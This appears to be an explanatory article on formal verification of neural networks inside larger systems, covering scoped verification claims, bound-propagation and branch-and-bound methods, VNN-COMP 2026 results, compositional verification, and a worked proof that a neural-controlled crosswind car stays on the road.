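# Verifying a neural component inside a larger system: what is checked, under which assumptions, and what follows for the whole

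## What it means to verify part of a system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers have long applied it to processors, operating systems and control software. Many newer systems also contain a neural component, which is a trained neural network that performs one function, such as recognising objects in a camera image or choosing a steering correction. When developers call such a system verified, the proof usually covers only one part, and it holds under conditions that somebody else has to check.

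A small example shows how the parts relate. A car drives along a straight road six units wide in a crosswind. A sensor measures, with some error, how far the car is from the middle of the road. At fixed intervals, the car's software passes the last two readings to a neural network, which outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) proved in *Vehicle* that this car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units. Boyer, Green and Moore had already proved, in *The use of a formal simulator*, that a conventional control program keeps a simulated vehicle within three units of its course in a varying crosswind.

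Replacing that program with a network splits the proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) represents the car as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is a model of the physical world. The theorem about staying on the road concerns all three, but the specialised program that checks the network analyses only N. It proves that for any two readings within 3.25 units of the middle of the road, the output falls inside a certain band. This statement relates input numbers to output numbers and includes no model of the wind or the road. If the wind shifted by 2 instead of 1, the statement would remain true, but the car could leave the road.

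In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) trace how information passes from sensors through a network to planning software and then into physical action, and how it can be lost at each boundary. They argue that even a formally proved property of the network gives practical assurance only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the surrounding system.

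### Three uses of the word "hybrid"

Systems of this kind are often called "hybrid", but the word has several meanings. In artificial intelligence it usually refers to a combination of machine learning with symbolic techniques (rules, logic or programs whose symbols have a stated meaning). *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) uses it in this sense. Such combinations are now more commonly called neurosymbolic AI, a category that *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly enough to include a language model that calls an ordinary program as a tool.

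Other systems combine a neural network with physical machinery, as in a drone or an insulin pump. Daggitt and colleagues call these neural-cyber-physical systems.

In control theory, "hybrid" describes a system whose state changes continuously, following differential equations, and also jumps between discrete modes, whether or not any part of the system is learned. A heated room with a thermostat is hybrid because the temperature drifts while the heater switches on and off, though it contains no neural network. The crosswind car contains a network, but its published model advances in discrete time steps, so control theorists would not call that model hybrid. They would use the word for a real car, which moves continuously while its software issues commands at intervals.

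Here, a hybrid system combines neural components with conventional software, symbolic reasoning or physical machinery. The crosswind car and an insurance program that passes certain cases to a trained model are both hybrid systems, but the thermostat is not.

### Properties, assumptions and guarantees

A property, or specification, is a precise statement of what a component or system must do. For a network it normally has two halves, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the verification problem for a network f as deciding whether

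for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

A single input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q is a counterexample, and it disproves the property. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), f returns its input unchanged, and the property requires an output of at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is within that range, but its output is also 0.99, which is less than 1, so the property is false.

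An assumption is a condition on the inputs, on other components or on the environment, and a guarantee is what holds when the assumptions do. Together they form a contract. To discharge an assumption is to show that it holds, by proof, by measurement or by monitoring the system as it runs. In the crosswind car, the limit of 3.25 on the readings is an assumption for the network. The proof about the rest of the car discharges it, because a car within 3 units of the middle, with a sensor error of at most 0.25, cannot produce a larger reading. No theorem about software can establish the limit on the wind, so the evidence for it would have to come from weather records or from an instrument on the car.

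In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes a verification task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning "in environment E, the model M satisfies property P". Including E makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit; a claim that omits E still depends on those assumptions. For a machine-learned model, Wing proposes a companion form, D, M ⊨ P, in which D stands for data, including data nobody has seen. She also asks how anyone can trust a specification of unseen data.

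A contract's guarantee applies only when its assumption holds. If the assumption can never hold, every component satisfies the contract, however bad it is. Adding assumptions therefore makes a proof easier but can make it worthless, so a reader has to check the assumptions before the guarantee.

Soundness and completeness are properties of the verifier, the program that does the checking, and do not measure the quality of the network. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. In practice, completeness is required only for the kinds of network and property that the verifier handles. Many verifiers can also return "unknown", which the stricter definition of completeness in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) rules out.

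A verifier that returns "unknown" for every query is sound, because it never reports that a property holds. One that returns "holds" for every query is complete under both definitions, but it would certify any network. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a network that violates the property, while an incomplete one wastes effort on networks that satisfy it.

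### Verification, validation and other evidence

A proof can show that a system has a stated property without showing that the property is the right one to require. Engineers treat these as separate questions. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA defines verification as showing that a product complies with each of its requirements, or "shall" statements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment.

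The crosswind theorem models the car's position as one number, so a car whose centre is 2.9 units from the middle of the road counts as being on the road, although nearly half of it hangs over the edge. Daggitt and colleagues also describe a network that chooses drug doses, with a proof that the concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit. A network that never gave any drug would satisfy that property too. Both theorems are correct, but deciding whether they capture what drivers and patients need requires validation, which no solver can do.

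NASA's definition allows verification by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, so an engineer can properly report a component as verified based on tests alone. Readers from computer science may miss this. Usage also varies within AI research, and few publications state what they mean as plainly as *Forethought* (2026). It describes a system that composes neural and symbolic reasoning steps, and uses "verification" to mean "contract checking plus empirical validation, not end-to-end formal correctness".

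A proof that a property holds covers every input in its stated range, while a test covers only the inputs that the tester ran. One failed test therefore refutes the property, but passing many tests does not prove it.

Statistical evidence extends test results to a larger population, but only under an assumption about how the tester chose the tests. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 pairs of readings independently and at random from those that the crosswind car meets in use, and the network gives an acceptable output on every one. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the software calls the network ten times a second, a failure rate at that bound would still mean about eleven bad outputs an hour. The bound also no longer holds if the car moves to a windier road, because the sample doesn't represent the readings there.

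One advantage of testing over proof is that a test drive involves the actual sensor, tyres and wind, whereas a proof concerns a model of them.

### What a scoped claim has to state

Scoped verification is verification of a named part of a system, for a named property, under stated assumptions. A claim of this kind needs five pieces of information. The crosswind network supplies all of them:

| What the claim must state | The crosswind car's network |
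|---|---|
| The part examined | The trained network, as stored in one model file |
| The property | The output stays within 1.25 of a value computed from the two readings |
| The inputs covered | Every pair of readings within 3.25 units of the middle of the road |
| The assumptions, and who discharges them | The readings stay in that range: the proof about the rest of the car shows this, given the limits on wind and sensor error. Those limits remain for whoever operates a real car to establish |
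| The method and its trusted base | An automatic solver called Marabou; the trusted base includes the solver and the Vehicle compiler, which translates the property for it |

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish its conclusion, including tools and models of the world. The verification claim should include it because the tools are programs, and a verifier may use a sound method but have bugs in its implementation. The test collection *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem.

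The best model for a claim to have verified part of a system comes from outside machine learning. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware, and its developers proved that its C code matches a formal specification. The research article *seL4* states in one sentence what they proved and in another what they assumed, which was that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The project's web page *What the Proofs Assume* details the assumptions, listing about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the condition that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory directly.

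The list of assumptions has changed over time. On some processor types, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. Other assumptions will stay, because no theorem can rule out a faulty chip or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. The seL4 developers write that people must validate assumptions about the physical world by other means.

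A claim like "the perception system is verified," of the kind found in product literature, leaves unclear what was checked and how. The "perception system" could be the camera, the network that labels its images, the software that follows labelled objects from frame to frame, or the whole chain. The claim also doesn't state which property was verified. "The network never misses a pedestrian" is very different from "small changes to the pixels never change the label," which would be true even of a network that labelled every image "empty road." The inputs might be all possible images or only those close to a few hundred stored ones. The result might assume daylight and a clean lens, in which case someone has to check that the lens is clean. "Verified" could mean a proof or a good score on a test set.

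With its scope stated, the claim might read: "For each of 500 stored daylight photographs, a named solver proved that changing every pixel by up to 1 per cent leaves the network's label the same. The proof depends on trusting the solver and the file format it reads. The camera team tests that the installed camera delivers comparable images. Nobody has examined the tracking software." This sounds weaker than the original sentence, but a reader can check it and see that the proof covers only those 500 photographs.

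### Why networks are hard to specify and to take apart

The perception claim is vague partly because a precise one is hard to write. As Cordeiro and colleagues describe, developers use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other. Anyone who could state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian could program the rule directly. The range of inputs is also hard to specify. A network needs to behave well on the images its camera will actually deliver, but in most applications no one has a mathematical definition of that set. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

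How hard it is to write a property to verify depends on the network's inputs. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a controller that advises an aircraft on avoiding another. Its network takes five measurements, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An engineer can specify this because each input has a unit and a meaning, whereas a single pixel in an image has neither in any useful sense.

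Engineers can also verify conventional software in parts, by proving each function correct and then combining the results. In the crosswind car, the software and the model of the world explicitly define position and velocity. The network works on readings of the same position, but nobody has assigned meanings to its internal values, and it has no subroutine for wind that an engineer could check separately. Research on explaining networks tries to work out what such values mean, but how much its results count as evidence must be examined separately.

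Daggitt and colleagues treat the network as a single abstract function, so the larger proof cannot reason about its interior. They accept this limitation and know of no practical case that requires such reasoning. They conjecture that a network with meaningful internal structure could be split into separately specified components. For now, most proofs about a network concern the relation between its inputs and outputs, and the verifier has to establish that relation from the network's arithmetic alone.

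## Checking a neural network against a stated property

Let D be the set of inputs that meet a property's input condition, and P the set of outputs that the property permits. A verifier of a network f then has to decide whether

for every x in D, f(x) lies in P.

A much-studied property of this form is local robustness, which requires that small changes to one particular input leave the network's answer unchanged. For example, a computer stores a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 brightness values from 0 to 255. D could contain every image whose values each differ from the photograph's by at most 1, and P every output that ranks the photograph's correct label first. Each value then has up to three options, so D holds up to 3^3072 stored images. That number has 1,466 digits, so testing every image is impossible.

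The "clear of conflict" rule for the aircraft controller ACAS Xu has the same form. D contains every combination of the five measurements that describes another aircraft directly ahead and approaching, within stated limits. The network scores five possible advisories and the controller issues the one with the lowest score, so P contains the outputs in which some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".

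Neither proof would cover any input outside D. The image network could still mislabel the photograph after a change of 2 in one value or a slight turn of the camera, and the aircraft network could give bad advice at an angle just past the stated limit.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Neural networks alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1:

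h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The property to check is y ≤ 3.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks a lowest and highest value for each quantity. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This interval is an over-approximation, meaning a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. The bound y ≤ 4 is true but doesn't show whether y ≤ 3. For y to equal 4, x2 would have to be both 1, to make h1 equal 2, and −1, to make h2 equal 2. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it ignores that both sums use the same x2.

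Linear bounds keep that connection by expressing each quantity in terms of the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both sums and adding the results gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, and the resulting upper bound on y exactly equals the limit in the property, so the property holds. The same bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, although that is also true.

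Branch-and-bound closes such gaps. It divides the problem into cases, bounds each case separately, and divides further wherever the bound is still too loose. Each ReLU here is either on (its sum is positive or zero) or off, and within each combination the network is an ordinary linear formula:

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
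| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, which proves both y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5. Splitting without the linear formulas would not have been enough, because intervals alone still give an upper bound of 2 + 2 = 4 in the first row. A verifier does not always have to check every row. Once h1 is off, y equals h2, which is at most 2 whether h2 is on or off, so that case needs no further split.

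A verifier can also divide the input range. If it cuts the range of x2 into slices of width w, plain intervals give y ≤ 2 + w on every slice, so two slices are enough to prove y ≤ 3 and four are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. This works well for networks with a few inputs, but halving the range of every value in the photograph would produce 2^3072 pieces.

Current tools combine these techniques, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tightens them with an optimiser, and includes the on-or-off conditions of each branch when it computes the bounds. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, 2025) added a step that uses linear bounds to remove parts of the region that need no more checking, which reduced the number of subproblems by 96 per cent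 in some cases.

In the small network, clipping makes it possible to prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting any ReLU. Since y ≤ x1 + 2, the output can exceed 2.5 only where x1 is greater than 0.5. On that smaller region both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the line bounding the ReLU from above is tighter, and the same calculation gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

Verification using bounds without splitting is sound but incomplete. For ReLU networks, splitting into cases until every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive makes the method complete, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

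### Why exact checking is hard

Two ReLUs give four cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds eliminate most cases in practice, but probably no method can do so for every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one whenever one exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

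Checking a solution is easy because, once someone states which ReLUs are on, only linear constraints remain, and standard algorithms solve those efficiently. The hardness comes from the fact that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem called 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the quantity ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can compute one such term for each clause and output

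y1 = 1 − (the sum of the terms),

which equals 1 exactly when every clause holds.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the 3-SAT problem. A second output, y2, adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. This expression is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring y2 ≤ 0 rules out the values in between. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would solve every such problem fast.

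The 2026 competition included a set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half the formulas have a solution, and the organisers knew in advance which ones. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. NP-completeness concerns the worst case and doesn't determine how long a particular network will take to check.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. Another test set, Relusplitter, rewrites networks into equivalent ones in which more ReLUs can be either on or off, so verifiers have more cases to separate.

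A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a verdict that the property holds. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* explains that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, whereas few verifiers write out a proof that no counterexample exists, and those proofs tend to be extremely large. Most verdicts of "holds" therefore rest on trust in the tool. Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

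### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, to handle ReLUs, and it splits them into cases only when necessary. The team tested it on ACAS Xu, which uses 45 separate networks to produce its advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers learned in training.

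ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark. The competition's version applies four properties to all 45 networks and six others to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186, usually within a few seconds each. One of the slower problems took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds.

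"Solved" here means that the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. The property holds in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, looks for counterexamples and then computes optimised linear bounds without any splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, which shows how much branch-and-bound contributes.

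Because the original problems had largely been solved, the 2026 competition added harder variants written in a new specification language, in which one property can relate several runs of a network or several networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems in one set, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", while the next best tool solved 80 per cent.

### What the 2026 competition measured

The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and −150 for an incorrect answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scores 100, which gives a set of 12 problems the same weight as a set of 1,080.

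Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 sets containing 3,373 problems. The leading six tools performed as follows:

| Tool | Score | Share of problems solved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 52.7% | 1 |

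α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it finished second without a penalised answer.

The 93.8 per cent depends on the choice of problems, so it does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a developer's own network. α,β-CROWN solved all the problems on very small sentence classifiers, which make up almost a third of the total, and without them its share falls to 91 per cent. The proposers of several image sets lowered the share by removing the problems that basic linear bounds could already prove.

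Results for individual sets are more informative. These are the figures for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
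| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the tool proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs fixed. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller but far harder to verify, because their properties let every pixel change and the networks contain nonlinear operations other than ReLUs.

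Current models are much larger than most of these networks. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. A standard "base" vision transformer has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the competition's. Large language models commonly have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The sentence-classifier set avoids this problem by verifying only a two-layer network. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the two-layer network then classifies, and the proof does not cover the language model's step.

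### When nobody knows the right answer

For most competition problems, no one knows beforehand whether the property holds. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. This settles the dispute, except in borderline cases caused by rounding. But it exposes a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample; otherwise, the false verdict scores 10 points.

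On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have been right, but the result can't confirm it, because the set's designers had removed images for which a strong search found a counterexample. The designers warn that the set may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other sets.

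SoundnessBench, the collection designed to catch false proofs, contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there, and NeuralSAT received eight of its 94 penalties there. A penalty doesn't necessarily mean a false proof, because the organisers also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples. The lowest-ranked tool, Agate, received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a late bug had corrupted the counterexamples it submitted.

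Some entries also report "holds" without a proof. SobolBox searches for the network's extreme outputs and reports "holds" if those it finds are acceptable. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Splitting one network into parts

Verifiers can run out of memory as well as time. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, tested the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on increasingly deep ResNets, which are image classifiers built from repeated blocks of layers. Both tools ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card when the networks had more than nine blocks.

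Their system, CoVeNN, cuts a network into consecutive parts and runs an existing verifier on one part at a time. With two parts, N1 and N2, it looks for an intermediate condition I and proves two statements:

- if the input lies in D, the output of N1 satisfies I;
- if the input of N2 satisfies I, its output lies in P.

Together these prove the property for the whole network. The first part guarantees the condition I, and the second part assumes it. This condition is only a list of ranges for the numbers that pass across the cut, and it has no meaning in terms of the task, unlike a contract that an engineer might write for a subroutine.

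It is hard to find ranges that are wide enough to contain every output of N1 but narrow enough to prove the property of N2. In an example from Duong and colleagues, N1 passes two numbers to N2. A first, rough calculation gives ranges of −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, which hold for N1 but are too wide for N2. Searching for the most extreme values N1 produces gives −2 to 2 and −4 to 4, but a search can miss larger values, so these ranges may be false. CoVeNN then tries intermediate ranges of −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier cannot prove that these hold, but its attempt yields a bound on how far the true values might exceed each range. Widening the ranges by these bounds gives −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, which are proven for N1 and narrow enough for N2.

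The evaluation used seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. NeuralSAT alone proved 14 of the 140 properties, and CoVeNN using NeuralSAT proved 95. α,β-CROWN alone proved 11, and CoVeNN using it proved 59. Cutting the network without refining the ranges proved 45, so the refinement accounts for about half of the 95 proofs. On the deepest network, which has 110 layers, CoVeNN cut the network into three parts and proved 13 of the 20 properties, while neither tool alone could prove any.

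CoVeNN's gain comes almost entirely from fitting into memory. On the smallest ResNet, which the existing tools could already handle, it proved the same number of properties as they did. The networks are deep but not large. The 110-layer one has about 700,000 parameters, fewer than the competition's CIFAR-100 classifiers. Duong and colleagues say they did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would, which may have lowered its results.

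Cutting a network into parts loses information that refinement cannot always recover. Suppose CoVeNN cut the small network from earlier just after h1 and h2. Each of these can reach 2, so the narrowest valid range for each is 0 to 2, and these ranges prove only that y ≤ 4. The cut discards the fact that h1 and h2 never reach 2 together. CoVeNN also never reports a counterexample, because an apparent violation in the second part might start from a combination of values that the first part never produces. It therefore returns either "holds" or "unknown".

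### Robustness as a premise

Many of the proofs described so far concern local robustness, for example that a label stays the same when every pixel changes by 1/255. This is not a safety requirement in itself. One competition set covers camera movement, which is closer to what a robot encounters, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Rain, glare and unfamiliar objects alter an image far more. Each proof is also centred on images from a stored test set, and a car on the road will never see exactly those images again.

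This objection is right about what a robustness proof establishes alone. The proof can still serve as one premise in a larger argument. Imagine a machine that sorts metal parts under a fixed camera and constant lighting. Its engineers might argue as follows:

1. Every image the camera delivers differs by at most 2/255 in each value from one of 50 reference images of the same kind of part.
2. For each reference image, the network gives the correct label to every image within 2/255 of it.
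3. The software sends each part to the bin that matches its label.

If both premises hold, the machine never puts a part in the wrong bin. A verifier can prove the second premise, but the first is an assumption about cameras and lamps that the engineers have to support with measurements. On a public road, the premise corresponding to the first would be false, so the argument would fail even though the robustness proofs remained correct.

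The number of input values mainly determines whether a set of proofs, each covering one region, can cover everything a system will meet. Dividing each of ACAS Xu's five measurements into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes, which a verifier could check. Doing the same for a photograph with 3,072 values gives 10^3072 boxes, which is too many to check.

For images, developers can use robustness proofs statistically. One network in the competition was trained to be easier to verify. It labels 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly, and for 66.0 per cent of the 10,000, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct when each input value changes by up to 2/255. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent. If future images come from the same source as the test images, about two thirds of them should also keep their correct label under such changes. The comparable network for changes of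 up to 8/255 labels 57.2 per cent of images correctly, and the label is proven to stay correct for 35.5 per cent. Such figures can support a claim about how often small changes cause errors, but not a claim that they never do.

Another approach is to describe D in terms that matter to the system. In one competition set, the network under test begins with an image generator, which takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the generated picture. The property limits the error in this estimate, and a braking system could use that limit directly. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so anyone who applies it to a real camera has to assume the generator represents real scenes well enough.

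A region can also include points that don't correspond to real inputs. For the sentence classifiers, the researchers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. A proof for the whole box covers all those variations. But the box also contains lists that may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found don't show that the classifiers would misclassify 662 real sentences.

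The crosswind network has neither problem. Its two inputs are distances, and D contains every pair of readings that can occur while the car is on the road and the sensor's error is within its limit, so the proof about the network applies directly in an argument about the car.

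## Combining a checked component with a proof about the rest

Marabou's check covers only the crosswind network, so a second proof has to connect its result to the complete car, W(S(N)), which joins the world, the software and the network. Daggitt and colleagues write Φ for the property that the whole system needs, which here is that the car stays on the road. They then choose a property ψ that concerns the network alone, and prove two statements:

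- the network check: ψ(N);
- the system proof: for every function f, if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

The trained network is one of the functions that the system proof covers, so the two statements together give Φ(W(S(N))).

A specialised solver can carry out the network check, which involves no physics. The system proof deals with the physics and holds for every f that satisfies ψ. It therefore can't use the weights or layers of N, and ψ has to state every property of the controller that the proof relies on. Engineers write the proof in an interactive theorem prover, a program in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks each step. They can finish it before anyone has trained a network, and if developers retrain the network later, they only have to rerun the network check.

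Because of this separation, the system proof must hold for every function that satisfies ψ, so it can fail even though the trained network would have kept the car on the road. Developers need a ψ that is strong enough for the system proof to succeed but weak enough that they can train a network that passes the check.

### The crosswind car in full

The model describes the car with four numbers: the wind speed w, the position p (0 is the middle of the road and the edges are at −3 and 3), the sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. A prime marks the value one step later. At each step the numbers change as follows, where c is the controller:

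w' = w + d, where the wind shift d is between −1 and 1
p' = p + v + w'
s' = p' + e', where the sensor error e' is between −0.25 and 0.25
v' = v + c(s', s)

The shifts and errors can take any values within their limits, including the worst possible sequence, so the proof needs no probabilities. The property ψ is

|c(s', s) + 2s' − s| < 1.25 whenever |s'| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25.

If the car has just moved from p to p' and nothing changes, it will move by the same amount again and arrive at 2p' − p. The readings s and s' give 2s' − s as an estimate of that point, so a command of −(2s' − s) would bring the car back to the middle. The network's command may differ from this ideal by some δ with |δ| < 1.25, which gives c(s', s) = −2s' + s + δ.

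The position after the next step, p'', follows by substitution. If d'' is the next wind shift, then

p'' = p' + v' + w'' = p' + v + c(s', s) + w' + d''.

The last movement was p' − p = v + w', so this equals 2p' − p + d'' + c(s', s). Replacing c by its formula, s' by p' + e' and s by p + e gives

p'' = 2p' − p + d'' − 2(p' + e') + (p + e) + δ = d'' − 2e' + e + δ.

The old positions cancel. The car's next position depends only on the latest wind shift, the last two sensor errors and the network's deviation, so

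|p''| < 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3.

This step relied on ψ, which applies only if both readings were within 3.25. The sensor adds at most 0.25, so both readings were within that limit if the car was within 3 units of the middle at both steps. The new position is also within 3, so the next reading is within 3.25 and ψ applies again. The argument therefore repeats for any number of steps.

The induction also needs two positions as its starting point. Imandra, the maker of one of the theorem provers, presents the original problem in its documentation with the vehicle starting at (0, 0, 0), meaning no wind, no displacement and no sideways velocity. If the stored reading is also 0, the first position equals the first wind shift, so it is at most 1 unit from the middle. From the second position onwards the formula applies, with e = 0 for the initial reading. The starting state is also an assumption,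 because the network's commands take effect one step later and cannot influence the first position. A vehicle that started with a sideways velocity of 3 could be 4 units from the middle before the first command took effect.

The following run obeys every limit but combines bad wind, bad readings and a poor network:

| Step | Wind speed | Position | Reading (error) | Ideal command | Network's command | New velocity |
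|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0) | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 (+0.25) | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 (−0.25) | −1.25 | −0.05 | −1.55 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.95 | | | | |

The car ends 0.05 units from the edge. The 1.25 in ψ uses the whole margin, so if ψ permitted a larger deviation, some controller could steer the car off the road.

The theorem assumes a limit on how fast the wind changes but not on how strong it becomes. After 100 shifts of 1 in the same direction, the wind speed is 100. The modeled car stays on the road only because its sideways velocity can reach about −100, and a real car would lose its grip long before that.

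### What happens with a worse sensor

Suppose the sensor error can reach 0.5. The same calculation now gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, and the system proof fails. The run in the table, with sensor errors of +0.5 and −0.5 and the same deviations from the ideal command, puts the car at 3.7. The network check is unchanged because ψ doesn't include the sensor error.

The failure shows that some controller satisfying ψ can leave the road, but the trained network might still stay on it. A controller that always gave the ideal command would stay within 2.5 units even with the worse sensor. If the network stays close to the ideal command, the engineers can use that in the proof only by writing it into ψ. In general, with a wind shift of at most 1, a sensor error of at most E and a deviation from the ideal command below D, the position stays below 1 + 3E + D. For E = 0.5, it is enough to check that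 the deviation is below 0.5 for all readings up to 3.5. For E = 2/3, the wind and sensor error alone account for all 3 units available, so no bound on the deviation makes this argument work.

### Stating the property once

The two proofs concern the same ψ only if both tools received the same statement. For the car, the physical model uses distances from −4 to 4, but the network takes inputs from 0 to 1, so the software converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8 before calling the network. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 in the physical model becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625 for the network. Developers also need a third version of the property that a training program can use.

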